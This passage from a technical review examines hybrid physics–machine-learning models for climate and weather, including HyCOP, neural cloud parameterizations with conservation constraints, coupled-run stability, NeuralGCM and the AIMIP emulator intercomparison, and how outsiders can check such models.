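Another response is to keep the conventional solvers and learn only how to combine them. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *HyCOP* that people overstate how much computation numerical methods need. Solving several interacting processes together takes a lot, they say, but a good solver for a single process often runs faster than a neural network. Their system has one module for each process, either a numerical solver or a learned network. A learned policy with only 50 to 100 adjustable numbers chooses which modules to run, in what order, and for how long.

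In Zhao and colleagues' main example, a substance drifts with a current, spreads out and reacts. To predict its state after 0.5 units of time, the policy runs the drift module for 0.20, spreading for 0.06, drift again for 0.16 and the reaction for 0.08. An outsider can read this short program, rerun it, and test each module separately on a problem with a known answer. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the total error is at most the sum of the error from running the processes in turn, when in nature they act together, and the error from inaccuracies in the modules.

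The researchers tested whether failures can be traced by giving the system only drift and spreading and asking it to predict data that included a reaction. The errors were concentrated where the reaction was strongest. The researchers could then add a textbook reaction solver, or train a network on the discrepancy, and relearn only the policy. A single network for the whole problem gives little indication of which process it got wrong. They also report errors about a tenth of those of single networks when conditions moved outside the training range, for example from smooth water waves to a dam break. Replacing the boundary module with one for solid walls, without retraining, gave a further fourfold improvement.

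This is good evidence that modular structure helps to locate an error, although the experimenters knew beforehand which process was missing. Modules can still compensate for each other's errors in two ways. First, a network trained on the discrepancy will absorb whatever the other modules get wrong, including the error from running them in turn, so it would be only partly accurate to call it the missing reaction. Second, the policy could hide a fault by changing how long each module runs. In the physical system, drift, spreading and reaction all act for the full 0.5 units of time, and classical splitting methods would run each module for that long, but the learned program runs spreading for 0.06. Training chooses these durations to minimise the total error, so the policy could compensate for a sluggish drift module by running it longer. A checker should therefore test each module on its own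 and not treat the learned durations as measurements of how much each process mattered.

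## Learned cloud physics with conservation laws built in

Climate modelling is a good test of how much it helps to check a learned module separately, because researchers have scored the same networks both on their own and inside a running climate model. A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes, typically 50 to 100 km wide, and solves the equations of motion for the average conditions in each. Clouds can be only a few hundred metres across, too small for these boxes to represent, but they carry heat and water upwards, make rain and reflect sunlight. The model needs a parameterization, a formula that estimates the combined effect of the clouds in a box from the box's average temperature, humidity and wind. Traditional parameterizations mix theory with adjustable numbers that modellers tune to observations, and they are a major reason models disagree about future warming.

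Finer models simulate the larger clouds directly but take far too much computing to run for a century. So researchers run a fine model briefly and use its output to train a network to predict the heating and moistening that clouds cause in each box from the average conditions there. The network then replaces the parameterization, and the equations of motion stay the same. This is the water-store design in which a network replaces the outflow rule.

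### The first stable multi-year run and its limits

Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018), in *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, tried this on an imaginary planet covered by ocean. Each column of their global model contained a small cloud model, which advanced in 20-second steps. One simulated year supplied about 140 million training examples. The network took in 94 numbers describing a column (temperature, humidity and north–south wind at 30 levels, plus four values such as surface pressure and sunlight) and returned 65, mostly heating and moistening rates.

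Inside the global model, the network ran stably for years, including a 50-year test, and the whole model ran about ten times faster than the one it imitated. The network reproduced the single tropical rain belt and the heaviest rain, whereas the traditional parameterization produced two rain belts and too much drizzle. It also roughly conserved the energy of each column, although it was not trained to. The researchers could not check water conservation in the same way because they had left out cloud water and ice to simplify the problem.

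They then warmed the ocean everywhere, by up to 4 K. The network had been trained only on the original climate, and at 4 K its rain belt became indistinct and large temperature errors appeared. A network trained only on the warm climate failed at the poles of the original climate, which were colder than anything in its training data. A third network, trained on half a year of data from each climate, did well in both and at the intermediate warming steps. All three models had the same equations of motion, so those equations did not prevent errors when the network received inputs unlike its training data.

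### Making the budgets close

Approximate conservation is risky in a climate model, because a small false source of energy can add up over decades. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, made a similar network conserve energy, water, and both solar and infrared radiation in every column. The solar budget is the simplest. Sunlight that enters the top of a column either warms the air on the way down or reaches the surface, so

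$$F_{\text{surface}} = F_{\text{top}} - \sum_{z=1}^{30} a_z,$$

where $F$ is the net downward flux of sunlight and $a_z$ is the amount absorbed at level $z$. The network predicts $F_{\text{top}}$ and the 30 values of $a_z$, and a final layer with no trainable weights computes $F_{\text{surface}}$ by subtraction. Three more such layers compute the infrared flux at the surface, then the moistening of the lowest level of air, then its heating. The network predicts 214 outputs and the fixed layers supply four. Training scores all of them, so an error in a remainder still corrects the weights that caused it.

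Beucler and colleagues compared this hard constraint with a penalty and with no constraint at all. Both columns below are mean squares, in $\text{W}^2\,\text{m}^{-4}$:

| Network | Prediction error | Budget violation |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 149 | 90 |
| Penalty with 1 per cent of the weight | 151 | 38 |
| Hard constraint | 152 | about $10^{-9}$ |

A mean squared violation of 90 means a typical imbalance of about 9.5 watts per square metre in a single column, whereas doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds roughly 4 watts per square metre to the planet's energy budget. Imbalances in different columns can cancel, but nothing guarantees that they will. The unconstrained network predicted much better than a linear regression but violated the budgets more. Making the penalty heavier, with 99 per cent of the weight on conservation, cut the violation to 3 but raised the prediction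 error to about 380. The hard constraint reduced accuracy by about 2 per cent, which seems well worth it.

### What a closed budget can hide

Suppose a column has 100 units of energy to account for, and the true terms are 50, 25 and 25. The network predicts 60 for the first term and 25 for the second, and the final layer computes the third as the remainder, 15. The total is correct, but the first and third terms are wrong.

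A network that predicted all three terms freely might have given 60, 25 and 25. The total would have been 110 instead of 100, so a conservation check would have revealed an error of 10, but not which term was wrong. If the network had given 60, 15 and 25, the errors would have cancelled and the check would have passed. A conservation check can therefore detect only errors that don't cancel, and a hard constraint forces the network's errors to cancel. Under that constraint, the check can find only faulty code, such as a wrong sign in the final layer or a global model that loses energy after receiving the network's output.

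The real network also made errors that could not be detected by checking whether its budgets closed. Beucler and colleagues found that the hard constraint improved the combined heating and moistening term in the energy budget, but not its individual components. The outputs calculated as remainders also had extra error. When they moved the remainder from the surface to a level in the upper troposphere, the extra error moved there too. Giving the remainders more weight in training reduced the problem but made the network somewhat less accurate overall. Training without the constraint and computing the remainders afterwards was worse. In one pair of networks, this gave a squared error of 240 in the remainder for moistening, compared with 44 when the constraint was part of training.

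The remainder collects the errors of every other term in its budget, so a checker can test the sum of those errors by comparing the remainder with an independent measurement. An impossible remainder also shows that the network made an error. If the network had predicted 80 and 30, the remainder would have been $-10$, but the ground cannot absorb a negative amount of sunlight.

Exact conservation doesn't require mechanistic dynamics either. ACE2, an emulator of the global atmosphere built by Oliver Watt-Meyer and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, contains no equations of motion. A network predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, and a few lines of arithmetic then correct the prediction. To conserve dry air, whose total mass hardly changes, the code adjusts the surface pressure by the same small amount everywhere. To conserve water, it rescales the rain. If the world's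 evaporation averages 3.0 mm a day and the air gains 0.1 mm of vapour, rainfall must average 2.9 mm. If the network predicts 3.2 mm, the code multiplies the rain in every grid cell by $2.9/3.2$, or about 0.91. A final step attributes any remaining imbalance in each column to water carried in or out by the wind. The global totals are then exact, but if the network puts a storm in the wrong country, the correction in this example leaves it there and reduces its rain by 9 per cent. An outsider can therefore infer very little about whether a climate model contains a mechanism from the fact that it conserves mass and water.

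### Accurate alone, unstable together

In an isolated test, every input comes from the fine simulation, so a mistake affects only one prediction. In a coupled run, the network's output changes its own next input. If it makes a column slightly too moist, it may respond to the extra moisture by adding more, and the model can drift into conditions that never occurred in the training data. Rare conditions also barely affect an average test score, but they will occur in a simulation that runs for years.

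A network can also score well by relying on links that aren't causal. *Interpretable multiscale Machine Learning-Based Parameterizations of Convection for ICON* (Heuer and colleagues, 2023) examines networks for ICON, a German weather and climate model, using Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs. The network that scored best when tested on its own had learned non-causal links to precipitation, and it performed poorly once coupled to ICON. A network without those links ran more stably and seemed to predict rain better. Inspecting the learned part was worthwhile here, because choosing by score alone would have meant picking the wrong network.

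The clearest measurements of the gap come from Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*. They replaced ICON's scheme for cloud microphysics, using 12 days of a global simulation with a 5 km grid as training data, and ran the result on an 80 km grid. The isolated score here is $R^2$, the share of the variation that the network explains:

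| Training examples | Network weights | Isolated $R^2$ | Stable coupled run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,000 | 0.674 | 5 days |
| 20 million | 6,700 | 0.681 | 2 months |
| 1 million | 340,000 | 0.694 | 4 months |
| 20 million | 23,000 | 0.702 | 9 months |
| 20 million | 88,000 | 0.713 | 2 years |
| 5 million | 340,000 | 0.722 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 340,000 | 0.733 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 340,000 | 0.742 | at least 10 years |

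Sarauer and colleagues conclude that isolated skill is a poor measure of stability. That may be slightly harsh, because models with higher scores almost always ran longer. But the differences in score are tiny, and nobody could have known without running the coupled model that a model scoring 0.733 would crash after six years and one scoring 0.742 would not.

Stability also depended on safeguards outside the network. The model crashed within days without a rule against negative amounts of water. It ran for the full decade with that rule and a limit on how fast conditions could change, although these rules typically took effect at fewer than 0.1 per cent of grid points in a time step. A stricter conservation law, which forced water to balance within every grid cell, moved clouds to the wrong heights, so the researchers left it out of the final model. The classical scheme balances water over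 a whole column, partly because rain leaves the cell where it formed.

The decade-long run reproduced the observed climate about as well as the classical scheme did. Before the comparison, the researchers had tuned the rest of ICON separately for each scheme. The mismatch with observations in January was 0.14 for both, but in July it was 0.47 with the network and 0.21 with the classical scheme. All 12 training days came from one northern winter, and Sarauer and colleagues suspect that the network had learned January's clouds too closely. They also think that the tuning partly offset an excess of cloud in the version with the network. Here the parameters of the mechanistic part compensate for an error in the learned part, which is the reverse of the river example. The network removed two tuning parameters from the cloud scheme, which leaves somewhat less room for such compensation, but 15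 others remained.

Other recent work suggests that stability is becoming routine, at least on coarse grids. In *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) coupled 90 networks to a climate model with only 384 columns for the whole globe. They used six designs, five from the winners of a public competition and one from earlier research, and trained each in five ways from three random starting points. Most of the networks ran stably for the planned four or five years, even with the cloud water and ice that Rasp and colleagues had left out.

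The exceptions were hard to foresee. Extra inputs, such as recent changes in temperature and humidity, improved every design's score in isolation. After coupling, however, the design that had won the competition crashed within ten days when given these inputs. Another design built up large temperature errors without the extra inputs but had the lowest temperature error of all with them. In a few cases, a design ran well from two random starting points and crashed from the third. The average biases were much more predictable, since they looked nearly the same in isolation and after coupling. A checker can therefore learn something about a network's typical errors from an isolated test, but much less about whether the coupled model will run without crashing.

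*Sampling Hybrid Climate Simulation at Scale to Reliably Improve Machine Learning Parameterization*, from the climate-modelling research project M2LInES, covers 2,970 runs in which a neural network was coupled to a climate model. Networks with lower error when tested alone generally gave better coupled results, though some design choices destabilised the model. One way to address this problem is to train the network while it is coupled, as Google's hybrid model NeuralGCM does, but this makes the learned part harder to judge on its own.

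### Inputs that stay familiar as the climate warms

Much of the failure at 4 K comes from the units of the network's inputs. Near a tropical sea surface, air at 80 per cent relative humidity contains about 16 grams of vapour per kilogram at 25 °C and about 20 grams at 29 °C. If a network takes its humidity input in grams per kilogram, its training data may not include values as high as 20. Relative humidity, which measures vapour as a share of what the air can hold, is 80 per cent in both cases.

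*Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021) turns this into a general method. It uses physical knowledge to transform a network's inputs and outputs so that their distributions change as little as possible between climates, and reports that cloud parameterizations generalise better as a result. Transforming the outputs matters too, because warm air has more vapour to condense than cool air at the same relative humidity, so a familiar input can still require an unfamiliar output.

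*CERA* (2025) has a network learn the transformation instead. One part of the system trains on inputs from both the present climate and one 4 K warmer, and learns a description that suits both. The part that predicts the effect of the clouds trains on correct outputs from the present climate only. This reduces the need for compute-intensive, high-resolution simulations of a warmer world, where training data are hardest to get.

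Beucler and colleagues found in *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (2020) that networks obeying conservation laws could still fail in the tropics of a warmer climate. M2LInES lists using relative humidity as an input and training on a range of climates among the changes that improve coupled runs. Transformed inputs such as relative humidity probably reduce the need for data from warmer climates but don't remove it.

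The transformed inputs also make it easy for an outsider to check where the network is extrapolating. Anyone can compare their values in a warm simulation with those in the training data, without knowing the correct outputs. Oliver and colleagues recommended the same check for the stretching of a building material. It cannot show that the relation between inputs and outputs is still the same in the warmer climate.

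### Does the network represent a process?

In *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?*, the philosopher Kawamleh (2021) argues that replacing process-based parameterizations with networks weakens the grounds for trusting climate projections. A traditional parameterization rests on a stated physical assumption, which scientists can test separately. For example, modellers once commonly assumed that deep clouds form only where the air has a particular kind of instability. Observations in the 1970s showed less cloud activity where that instability was greater, which lowered confidence in models built on the assumption. A network has no stated assumption that scientists could test in this way.

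The only remaining evidence is the fit between the network's output and the data, which Kawamleh considers weak. The network is trained to produce a good fit, and the fine model that supplies the data was itself tuned. She lists four studies, including the one by Rasp and colleagues, in which learned parameterizations failed to generalise, and attributes the failures to the lack of any representation of the physical process.

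The best reply to Kawamleh comes from the experiment she criticises. Rasp and colleagues also trained a network on both climates, and it worked in both, even though it represented convection no more than the network that failed. The range of the training data is enough to explain the difference. Kawamleh also interprets the results as showing that the network worked at 3 K but not at 4 K. However, the 3 K test warmed one side of the tropics and cooled the other, while the 4 K test warmed the entire ocean, so the tests differed in more than the size of the temperature change.

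Fit is also no longer the only evidence available. Heuer and colleagues found a non-causal link by inspecting a network, and researchers can sometimes extract a testable statement from one. *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value* (2024) condenses what networks had learned about cloud cover into a ten-parameter equation that rivals deep learning in accuracy. Scientists can compare such an equation with observations, much as they did with the old assumption about unstable air.

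Kawamleh's worry about trust is better supported than her explanation of the failures. A network trained on two simulated climates is reliable for climates between them only if the fine model simulated the warmer one correctly, and nobody has observed that climate. The main reason to trust the fine model is that it solves equations for the air rising and sinking in clouds, the kind of process representation she values, although it still parameterizes droplets and small-scale turbulence. An outsider checking a projection from the hybrid therefore needs the fine simulation and a record of the conditions it covered, as well as the climate model and its network.

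## NeuralGCM and purely learned climate emulators under the same tests

Researchers mostly trained the networks in the last section on cloud physics alone, then added them to a climate model. NeuralGCM, Google's hybrid model of the global atmosphere, trains its network together with its equations of motion. Several purely learned emulators now simulate the global atmosphere without equations of motion, and in 2026 researchers ran both kinds of model through the same experiments. The comparison is unusually direct, but it includes only one hybrid design.

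### A solver with a network in every column

Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, split the work by scale. A conventional solver, which climate scientists call the dynamical core, computes large-scale air motion from the standard fluid equations. It keeps track of wind, temperature, surface pressure, and water as vapour, droplets and ice. A neural network supplies the effect of everything those equations leave out, including clouds, rain, small-scale turbulence and the heating and cooling of air by radiation. If $x$ is the state of the atmosphere, then

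$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x) + N_\theta(c, b),$$

where $F$ is the solver's contribution and $N_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. The input $c$ describes one vertical column of air, and $b$ holds the sunlight, sea ice and sea surface temperature at that place. The same network serves every column on Earth. It returns rates of change for its column, the solver adds them to its own, and the model steps forward. To save computing time, the model typically re-evaluates the network only once per 30 minutes of simulated time. The network can add or remove heat and water within a column, but only the solver can carry them from one column to the next.

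Kochkov and colleagues wrote the solver to work with automatic differentiation, the technique PINNs use to compute their residuals. Each training run starts the model from a past day in ERA5, a European reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecasting model. The software runs the model forward, compares the result with ERA5 for the later time, and passes the error back through every solver step to the network's weights. The runs start at six hours and lengthen to as much as five days.

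The length of these runs matters a lot because small errors compound. If the network made some quantity 1 per cent too large in every half-hour, a test of single steps would barely detect the mistake. After five days, or 240 half-hours, the quantity would be about 11 times its correct value ($1.01^{240} \approx 11$). Training through the solver penalises this accumulated error, whereas training in isolation penalises only the 1 per cent.

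Training the network together with the solver makes the network hard to test by itself. It learns to supply whatever the solver lacks when the two together have to match ERA5, and on a grid of about 300 km that includes corrections for the solver's own numerical errors. A fine-resolution cloud simulation therefore doesn't give the correct output to compare it with. Such compensation, which was accidental in the river example, is part of the training objective here.

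### Emulators without a solver

ACE2, the emulator whose code corrects the global totals of air and water, feeds each six-hour prediction back into its network to make the next one, over decades of simulated time. DLESyM, from the University of Washington and NVIDIA, also works in six-hour steps but uses a different type of network and far fewer variables.

NVIDIA's cBottle is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It turns random noise into a plausible weather map for a given date and pattern of sea temperatures. It computes each map without using the previous one, so there is no step from Monday's weather to Tuesday's for an outsider to check. In the version discussed below, the noise changes gradually, so the maps do too.

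### Eight submissions, one experiment

The AI Model Intercomparison Project gave all these models the same task. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes eight submissions from six groups. Two are versions of NeuralGCM that share one underlying simulation and differ in how detailed their output is. The others are ACE2.1, DLESyM, cBottle, the related models ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen, and MD-1.5, a University of Maryland model that advances a month at a time.

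The rules allowed training only on ERA5 data for 1979–2014. Each model had to simulate the atmosphere from late 1978 to the end of 2024, with observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice as inputs, which left 2015–2024 as an out-of-sample test. DLESyM partly broke the training rule because its training data ran to mid-2016. The organisers also banned carbon dioxide as an input. Its concentration rises every year, so a network can use it to identify the year and learn when particular events happened instead of what caused them.

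On the historical record, most of the AI models had smaller average errors than GFDL-CM4, a conventional American climate model. This comparison slightly favored the AI models, since they had trained on ERA5 and the score measured distance from ERA5. In the held-out decade, which was a more informative test, NeuralGCM, DLESyM and the ArchesWeather pair reproduced the decade's extra warmth fairly well, while ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 were too cool.

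Finally, Henn and colleagues asked for runs with the sea surface 2 K and 4 K warmer everywhere. In physics-based models the land then warms by more than the sea. The sea-temperature input raises an awkward practical question here, because it has no values over land and many networks need a complete map. The groups had dealt with this in different ways:

| Model | Type | Sea-temperature input over land | Land when the sea warms |
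|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Hybrid | Learned surface values, so no gaps to fill | Warms more than the sea |
| DLESyM | Purely learned | Interpolated from nearby seas and warmed with them | Warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather pair | Purely learned | Long-term average, not warmed | Warms, without the extra land warming |
| ACE2.1 | Purely learned | Its own predicted land temperature | Cools |
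| cBottle | Purely learned | 290 K everywhere, not warmed | Cools |
| MD-1.5 | Purely learned | Long-term average, not warmed | Cools |

It is physically implausible for continents to cool when the ocean gets warmer. The three models that produced this result were also the three that had been too cool in 2015–2024, so an easy comparison with observations had already identified them.

### Can the solver take the credit?

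NeuralGCM may have done well because it contains equations of motion, which could plausibly help it simulate how a warm ocean heats the land. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways this happens in physics-based models: warmer and moister air blows inland, more infrared radiation comes down from the air above, and the upper atmosphere warms. NeuralGCM's solver does the first of these regardless of what its network has learned. B. Zhang and Merlis, who warmed the sea by 2 K in an earlier experiment, also emphasised the solver's role in constraining NeuralGCM's response.

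DLESyM has no solver and came about as close, but this is only weak evidence against the argument because its input may have supplied part of the land warming directly. The organisers' 4 K was added to its whole filled-in map, including the values over the continents. A separate input marks which cells are land, which encourages the network to ignore those values but doesn't force it to. For this reason, *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (Zhang, 2026) left DLESyM out of its study of how long land surfaces retain past conditions. cBottle was instead at a disadvantage, because its input showed warm seas around continents that were still at 290 K.

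Henn and colleagues doubt that the filling method explains everything, and their results support that doubt. Land cooled in ACE2.1 even though that model, like NeuralGCM, needed no filler. It warmed in both ArchesWeather models, which had unwarmed filler, as cBottle did.

Changes to training can also recover some of the missing warming without a solver. Yermakov and colleagues retrained a relative of ACE2 while randomly hiding up to 20 of its inputs, so that it couldn't rely on any single one. They also had the network predict each temperature as a departure from the global average surface temperature, similar to the use of relative humidity in cloud parameterizations. When the network predicted these departures, hiding inputs reduced the shortfall in the 2015–2024 warming trend from 0.28 to 0.18 K per decade. The remaining shortfall is still large, and they tested only the historical record,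 not a 4 K warming.

The success of one hybrid design is decent evidence that its solver helps, but it can't separate the solver's contribution from the rest of the design's. Rerunning DLESyM with the land values left unwarmed would help, as would entering a NeuralGCM in the project with the solver removed and everything else unchanged. Kochkov and colleagues built a version without the solver to compare three-day forecasts, but the project had no such entry.

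### The right warming from the wrong input

*Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models reproduced past changes for physically sensible reasons. In ERA5, land warmed by 0.96 K between 1981 and 2014. Physics-based models produced between 0.63 and 1.06 K of warming, while the AI models in AIMIP ranged from a cooling of 0.28 K to a warming of 1.18 K. Across all the paper's measures of temperature and humidity, the AI models' spread was two to six times that of the physics-based models. Both NeuralGCM entries followed ERA5 closely. For wind patterns, the two groups of models had similar spreads.

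A model can produce a realistic warming trend for the wrong reasons. In the ArchesWeather runs, land temperature jumped at random dates between 1981 and 1994, and the jumps started in the stratosphere. Accounting for them reduced the ratio of land to ocean warming by 34 per cent in ArchesWeather and 19 per cent in a related model.

The most informative test used the original ACE2, which takes carbon dioxide as an input and reproduces past warming well. Baxter and colleagues ran it 37 times with observed sea temperatures and rising carbon dioxide, then 37 times with the same sea temperatures but carbon dioxide fixed at an average value. In the second set, the land no longer warmed. Physics-based models given observed sea temperatures still produced 0.60 K of land warming when greenhouse gases and other outside influences were fixed at preindustrial levels, compared with 0.90 K with everything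 included. Most of the land warming in those models comes through the ocean, whereas ACE2 had learned to link land warming to its carbon dioxide input.

Comparing ACE2 with ERA5 could not have exposed this, because sea temperature and carbon dioxide rose together throughout the record. The difference appears only when someone changes one and leaves the other alone, as scientists do when they use a model to find causes. ACE2 did agree with the physics-based models on one measure of changing summer winds over Europe. Fixing carbon dioxide left 31 per cent of the trend in ACE2, and the corresponding experiment left the same share in the physics-based models.

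*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025) notes that NeuralGCM has no input for greenhouse gases or aerosols. If sea temperatures alone account for about 0.60 K of land warming, a model given only sea temperatures should not reach 0.96 K. Baxter and colleagues warn that a network trained without carbon dioxide can attribute the gas's effects to sea temperatures, which gives the right trend for the wrong reason. This error may partly explain NeuralGCM's close match to ERA5. However, when Zhang ran another version of NeuralGCM with a different record of sea temperatures, it warmed only a third as fast as ERA5.

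### Faults that the solver doesn't cure

About 20 km above the equator, the wind switches from easterly to westerly and back roughly every 28 months. Waves rising from the lower atmosphere drive this cycle, and sea temperatures don't set its timing. cBottle reproduced the cycle closely from 1980 to 2014, when its correlation with ERA5 was 0.98, but the correlation was −0.1 from 2015 to 2024.

Since cBottle generates each map independently, it cannot carry a cycle forward. Baxter and colleagues infer that it matched the pattern of sea temperatures to its training data and retrieved the stratosphere that went with it, which stopped working once the patterns were new. But cBottle did not memorise everything. Its year-to-year changes in land temperature matched ERA5 slightly better in the test decade than before, although the temperatures were 0.85 K too cold on average. Sea temperatures largely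 determine land temperature, so there was a real relationship to learn.

NeuralGCM doesn't reproduce the equatorial wind cycle either, even in its training years. In 37 long runs reported in *Benchmarking Atmospheric Circulation Variability in an AI Emulator* (Baxter, Pahlavan and colleagues, 2025), it tended to settle into mostly easterly or mostly westerly winds, often depending on the wind at the start. ACE2 had no regular cycle. Both models also missed the slow poleward drift, over about 150 days, of wind anomalies in the Southern Hemisphere. Training on errors over hours or days barely penalizes mistakes in such slow changes. Many physics-based models also get the equatorial cycle wrong, so that failure isn't unique to AI.

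Stratospheric cooling is a more serious case. Rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss have cooled the stratosphere while the lower atmosphere warmed. Most of the models in the intercomparison also cool the stratosphere, although neither cause is among their inputs. They have learned a historical correlation between a warm sea and a cold stratosphere rather than a physical mechanism. NeuralGCM does this too. When Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) warmed only the sea in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, NeuralGCM produced strong cooling in the tropical lower stratosphere, where physics-based models showed only a weak response. Chen and colleagues call the cooling probably nonphysical.

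The solver could not have prevented this, because NeuralGCM's network handles radiation and was never given the gas concentrations that determine it. Chen and colleagues traced how the error developed by separating heating by processes such as radiation from the temperature change of air that rises and expands or sinks and is compressed. In the tropics, the excess cooling came mostly from air rising too strongly. An error in the heating can cause such motion, so this finding narrows the search but doesn't identify the original fault.

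There is a similar gap over land, where neither NeuralGCM nor ACE2 represents soil moisture. Rain wets the soil, and evaporation from it then cools the air for weeks. Zhang measured how long summer temperature anomalies persisted over land relative to the ocean, and NeuralGCM reached about 97 per cent of ERA5's value, against 54 per cent for ACE2. But when he correlated evaporation with rainfall two to four weeks earlier, NeuralGCM reached only 19 per cent of ERA5's summer value, about the same as the ACE2 family. Someone who checked only temperature would have wrongly concluded that NeuralGCM reproduces the effects of soil moisture.

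### Is NeuralGCM realistic at 4 K?

Kochkov and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) tested NeuralGCM in warmer climates. With the sea 1 K or 2 K warmer, the model reproduced several well-established features of warming, such as extra warming in the upper troposphere. At 4 K the pattern was very different, and they judged it unrealistic. The simulated climate also drifted, and after 34 years the run with 1 K of warming differed by about 0.25 K from the value expected from the unwarmed run.

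In 2026, Chen and colleagues reported a more favourable result: NeuralGCM's large-scale responses were broadly consistent with those of physics-based models up to 4 K of warming. The two studies tested different versions of NeuralGCM. Kochkov and colleagues used a deterministic version and compared one run at each level of warming with one run of a single physics-based model. Chen and colleagues used a later version with random variation in its network, trained on ERA5 and satellite rainfall from 2001 to 2018. They averaged three 36-year runs at 2 K and at 4 K, added sets of 20 one-year runs, and compared them with seven physics-based models. The one-year runs used average sea temperatures as their baseline, and the 36-year runs used the observed sequence.

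Their results for air near the surface, in degrees of warming per degree of sea warming, are less reassuring at the top end than their summary suggests:

| Runs | Sea +1 K | Sea +2 K | Sea +3 K | Sea +4 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM, 36 years | – | 0.97 | – | 0.75 |
| NeuralGCM, one year | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Seven physics-based models | – | – | – | 1.05 |

At 4 K, the long NeuralGCM runs warmed by about 3.0 K and the physics-based models by about 4.2 K. Chen and colleagues give an average of 0.86 for the two long experiments, which obscures how much weaker the response was at 4 K than at 2 K. They note that the 2 K results are much closer to the physics-based models than the 4 K results, which is consistent with the earlier paper. NeuralGCM's global increase in rain was closer to that of the physics-based models, at 4.1 per cent per degree against 3.4.

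NeuralGCM got several wind patterns wrong. In the physics-based models, the Southern Hemisphere's jet stream moved towards the pole by 0.38 degrees of latitude per degree of warming. In NeuralGCM, it moved towards the equator by 0.64 degrees. The tropical circulation also failed to weaken, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a learned treatment of convection operating outside its training conditions. The solver calculates how air responds to heating, but it still produces the wrong wind if the network gives it the wrong pattern of heating.

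The newer study gives better evidence that NeuralGCM's global averages remain plausible at moderate warming and describes the failures at 4 K in more detail, but it doesn't overturn the older study. The intercomparison used another version, with additional learned outputs for conditions near the surface, and Henn and colleagues found that its surface temperatures at 4 K matched those of GFDL-CM4 fairly closely. Anyone who claims that NeuralGCM can simulate a warmer world therefore needs to specify the version and the variable.

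Chen and colleagues also fixed the global average surface pressure, which holds the total mass of air constant, much as ACE2's dry-air adjustment does. Without this constraint, only 22 of the 37 forty-year runs by Kochkov and colleagues stayed stable to the end, and they based their climate results on those 22. In the warming experiments, six of eight runs stayed stable at 1 K, six at 2 K and four at 4 K. When Baxter, Pahlavan and their team fixed the average pressure, all 37 of their runs finished.

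The correction is sensible, but the need to hold the total mass of air fixed suggests that the solver and the network together did not conserve it, as people would normally expect of a model built around equations of motion. An outsider should therefore ask what code surrounds a hybrid's equations, and how many runs the developers discarded, before relying on the equations.

### Physical probes and record heat

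Purely learned models can also pass tests of physical behaviour. Chen and colleagues describe four tests that Hakim and Masanam (2024) devised for Pangu-Weather, Huawei's purely learned forecasting model. One adds steady heating to the tropics, for which theory predicts a particular pair of rotating wind patterns. Another disturbs the balance between pressure and wind to see whether the simulated air settles back as it should. The other two introduce the beginnings of a mid-latitude storm and of an Atlantic hurricane. Pangu-Weather's responses agreed with theory in all four tests.

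These probes need no access to the network's interior, just as an outsider could test a river model by feeding it invented rain and warmth. But they start near today's average climate, and a model can pass them while handling ordinary forecasts less consistently. Kochkov and colleagues cite work showing that Pangu-Weather misrepresents how the balance between pressure and wind varies with height. They found a growing error of the same kind in GraphCast, another purely learned model. NeuralGCM kept the balance better than GraphCast, but a conventional forecasting model did slightly better than both.

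Chen and colleagues started NeuralGCM from 526 real winter storms over the North Pacific. It followed their development well for two days, but by the third day its storms were 50 to 63 per cent too strong and extensive. Its error was also larger in 1979–2000, before its training data began, than over the whole of 1979–2020 (0.45 against 0.38 on the study's scale), so having a solver doesn't remove the need to test on years outside the training data.

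Evidence from 2026 conflicts on record-breaking weather, which has been the standard example of something physical equations can predict and a neural network can't. *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, June 2026) reported that AI struggles with events that have no precedent in its training data. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) found the opposite for extreme heat over land. AI models that produce a range of possible outcomes clearly beat the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble, including for record-breaking events, in every region and at every forecast length examined. Weather station observations confirmed the result.

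Wessel and colleagues argue that many of the earlier failures came from comparing single forecasts that estimate different quantities. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average outcome. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 °C or 42 °C, its best single forecast is 39 °C, so it won't predict that a record of 41 °C will be broken. A probabilistic model can give a 50 per cent chance of breaking it. Their explanation is persuasive for heat, and it removes one common argument for keeping physical equations in a forecasting model. It is much less conclusive for climate, because a forecast of record heat starts from today's observed atmosphere and looks days ahead, whereas a sea that is 4 K warmer everywhere puts the whole planet outside the training data for decades.

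### No observations of a warmer world

Nobody can check the 4 K runs against measurements. Henn and colleagues say these experiments have no definitive ground truth, and they use physics-based models as the guide to what is plausible. NeuralGCM's solver uses the same kind of equations as those reference models, so agreement between them may partly reflect shared assumptions. A purely learned model would fail the test if it disagreed with the reference models, even if it was right.

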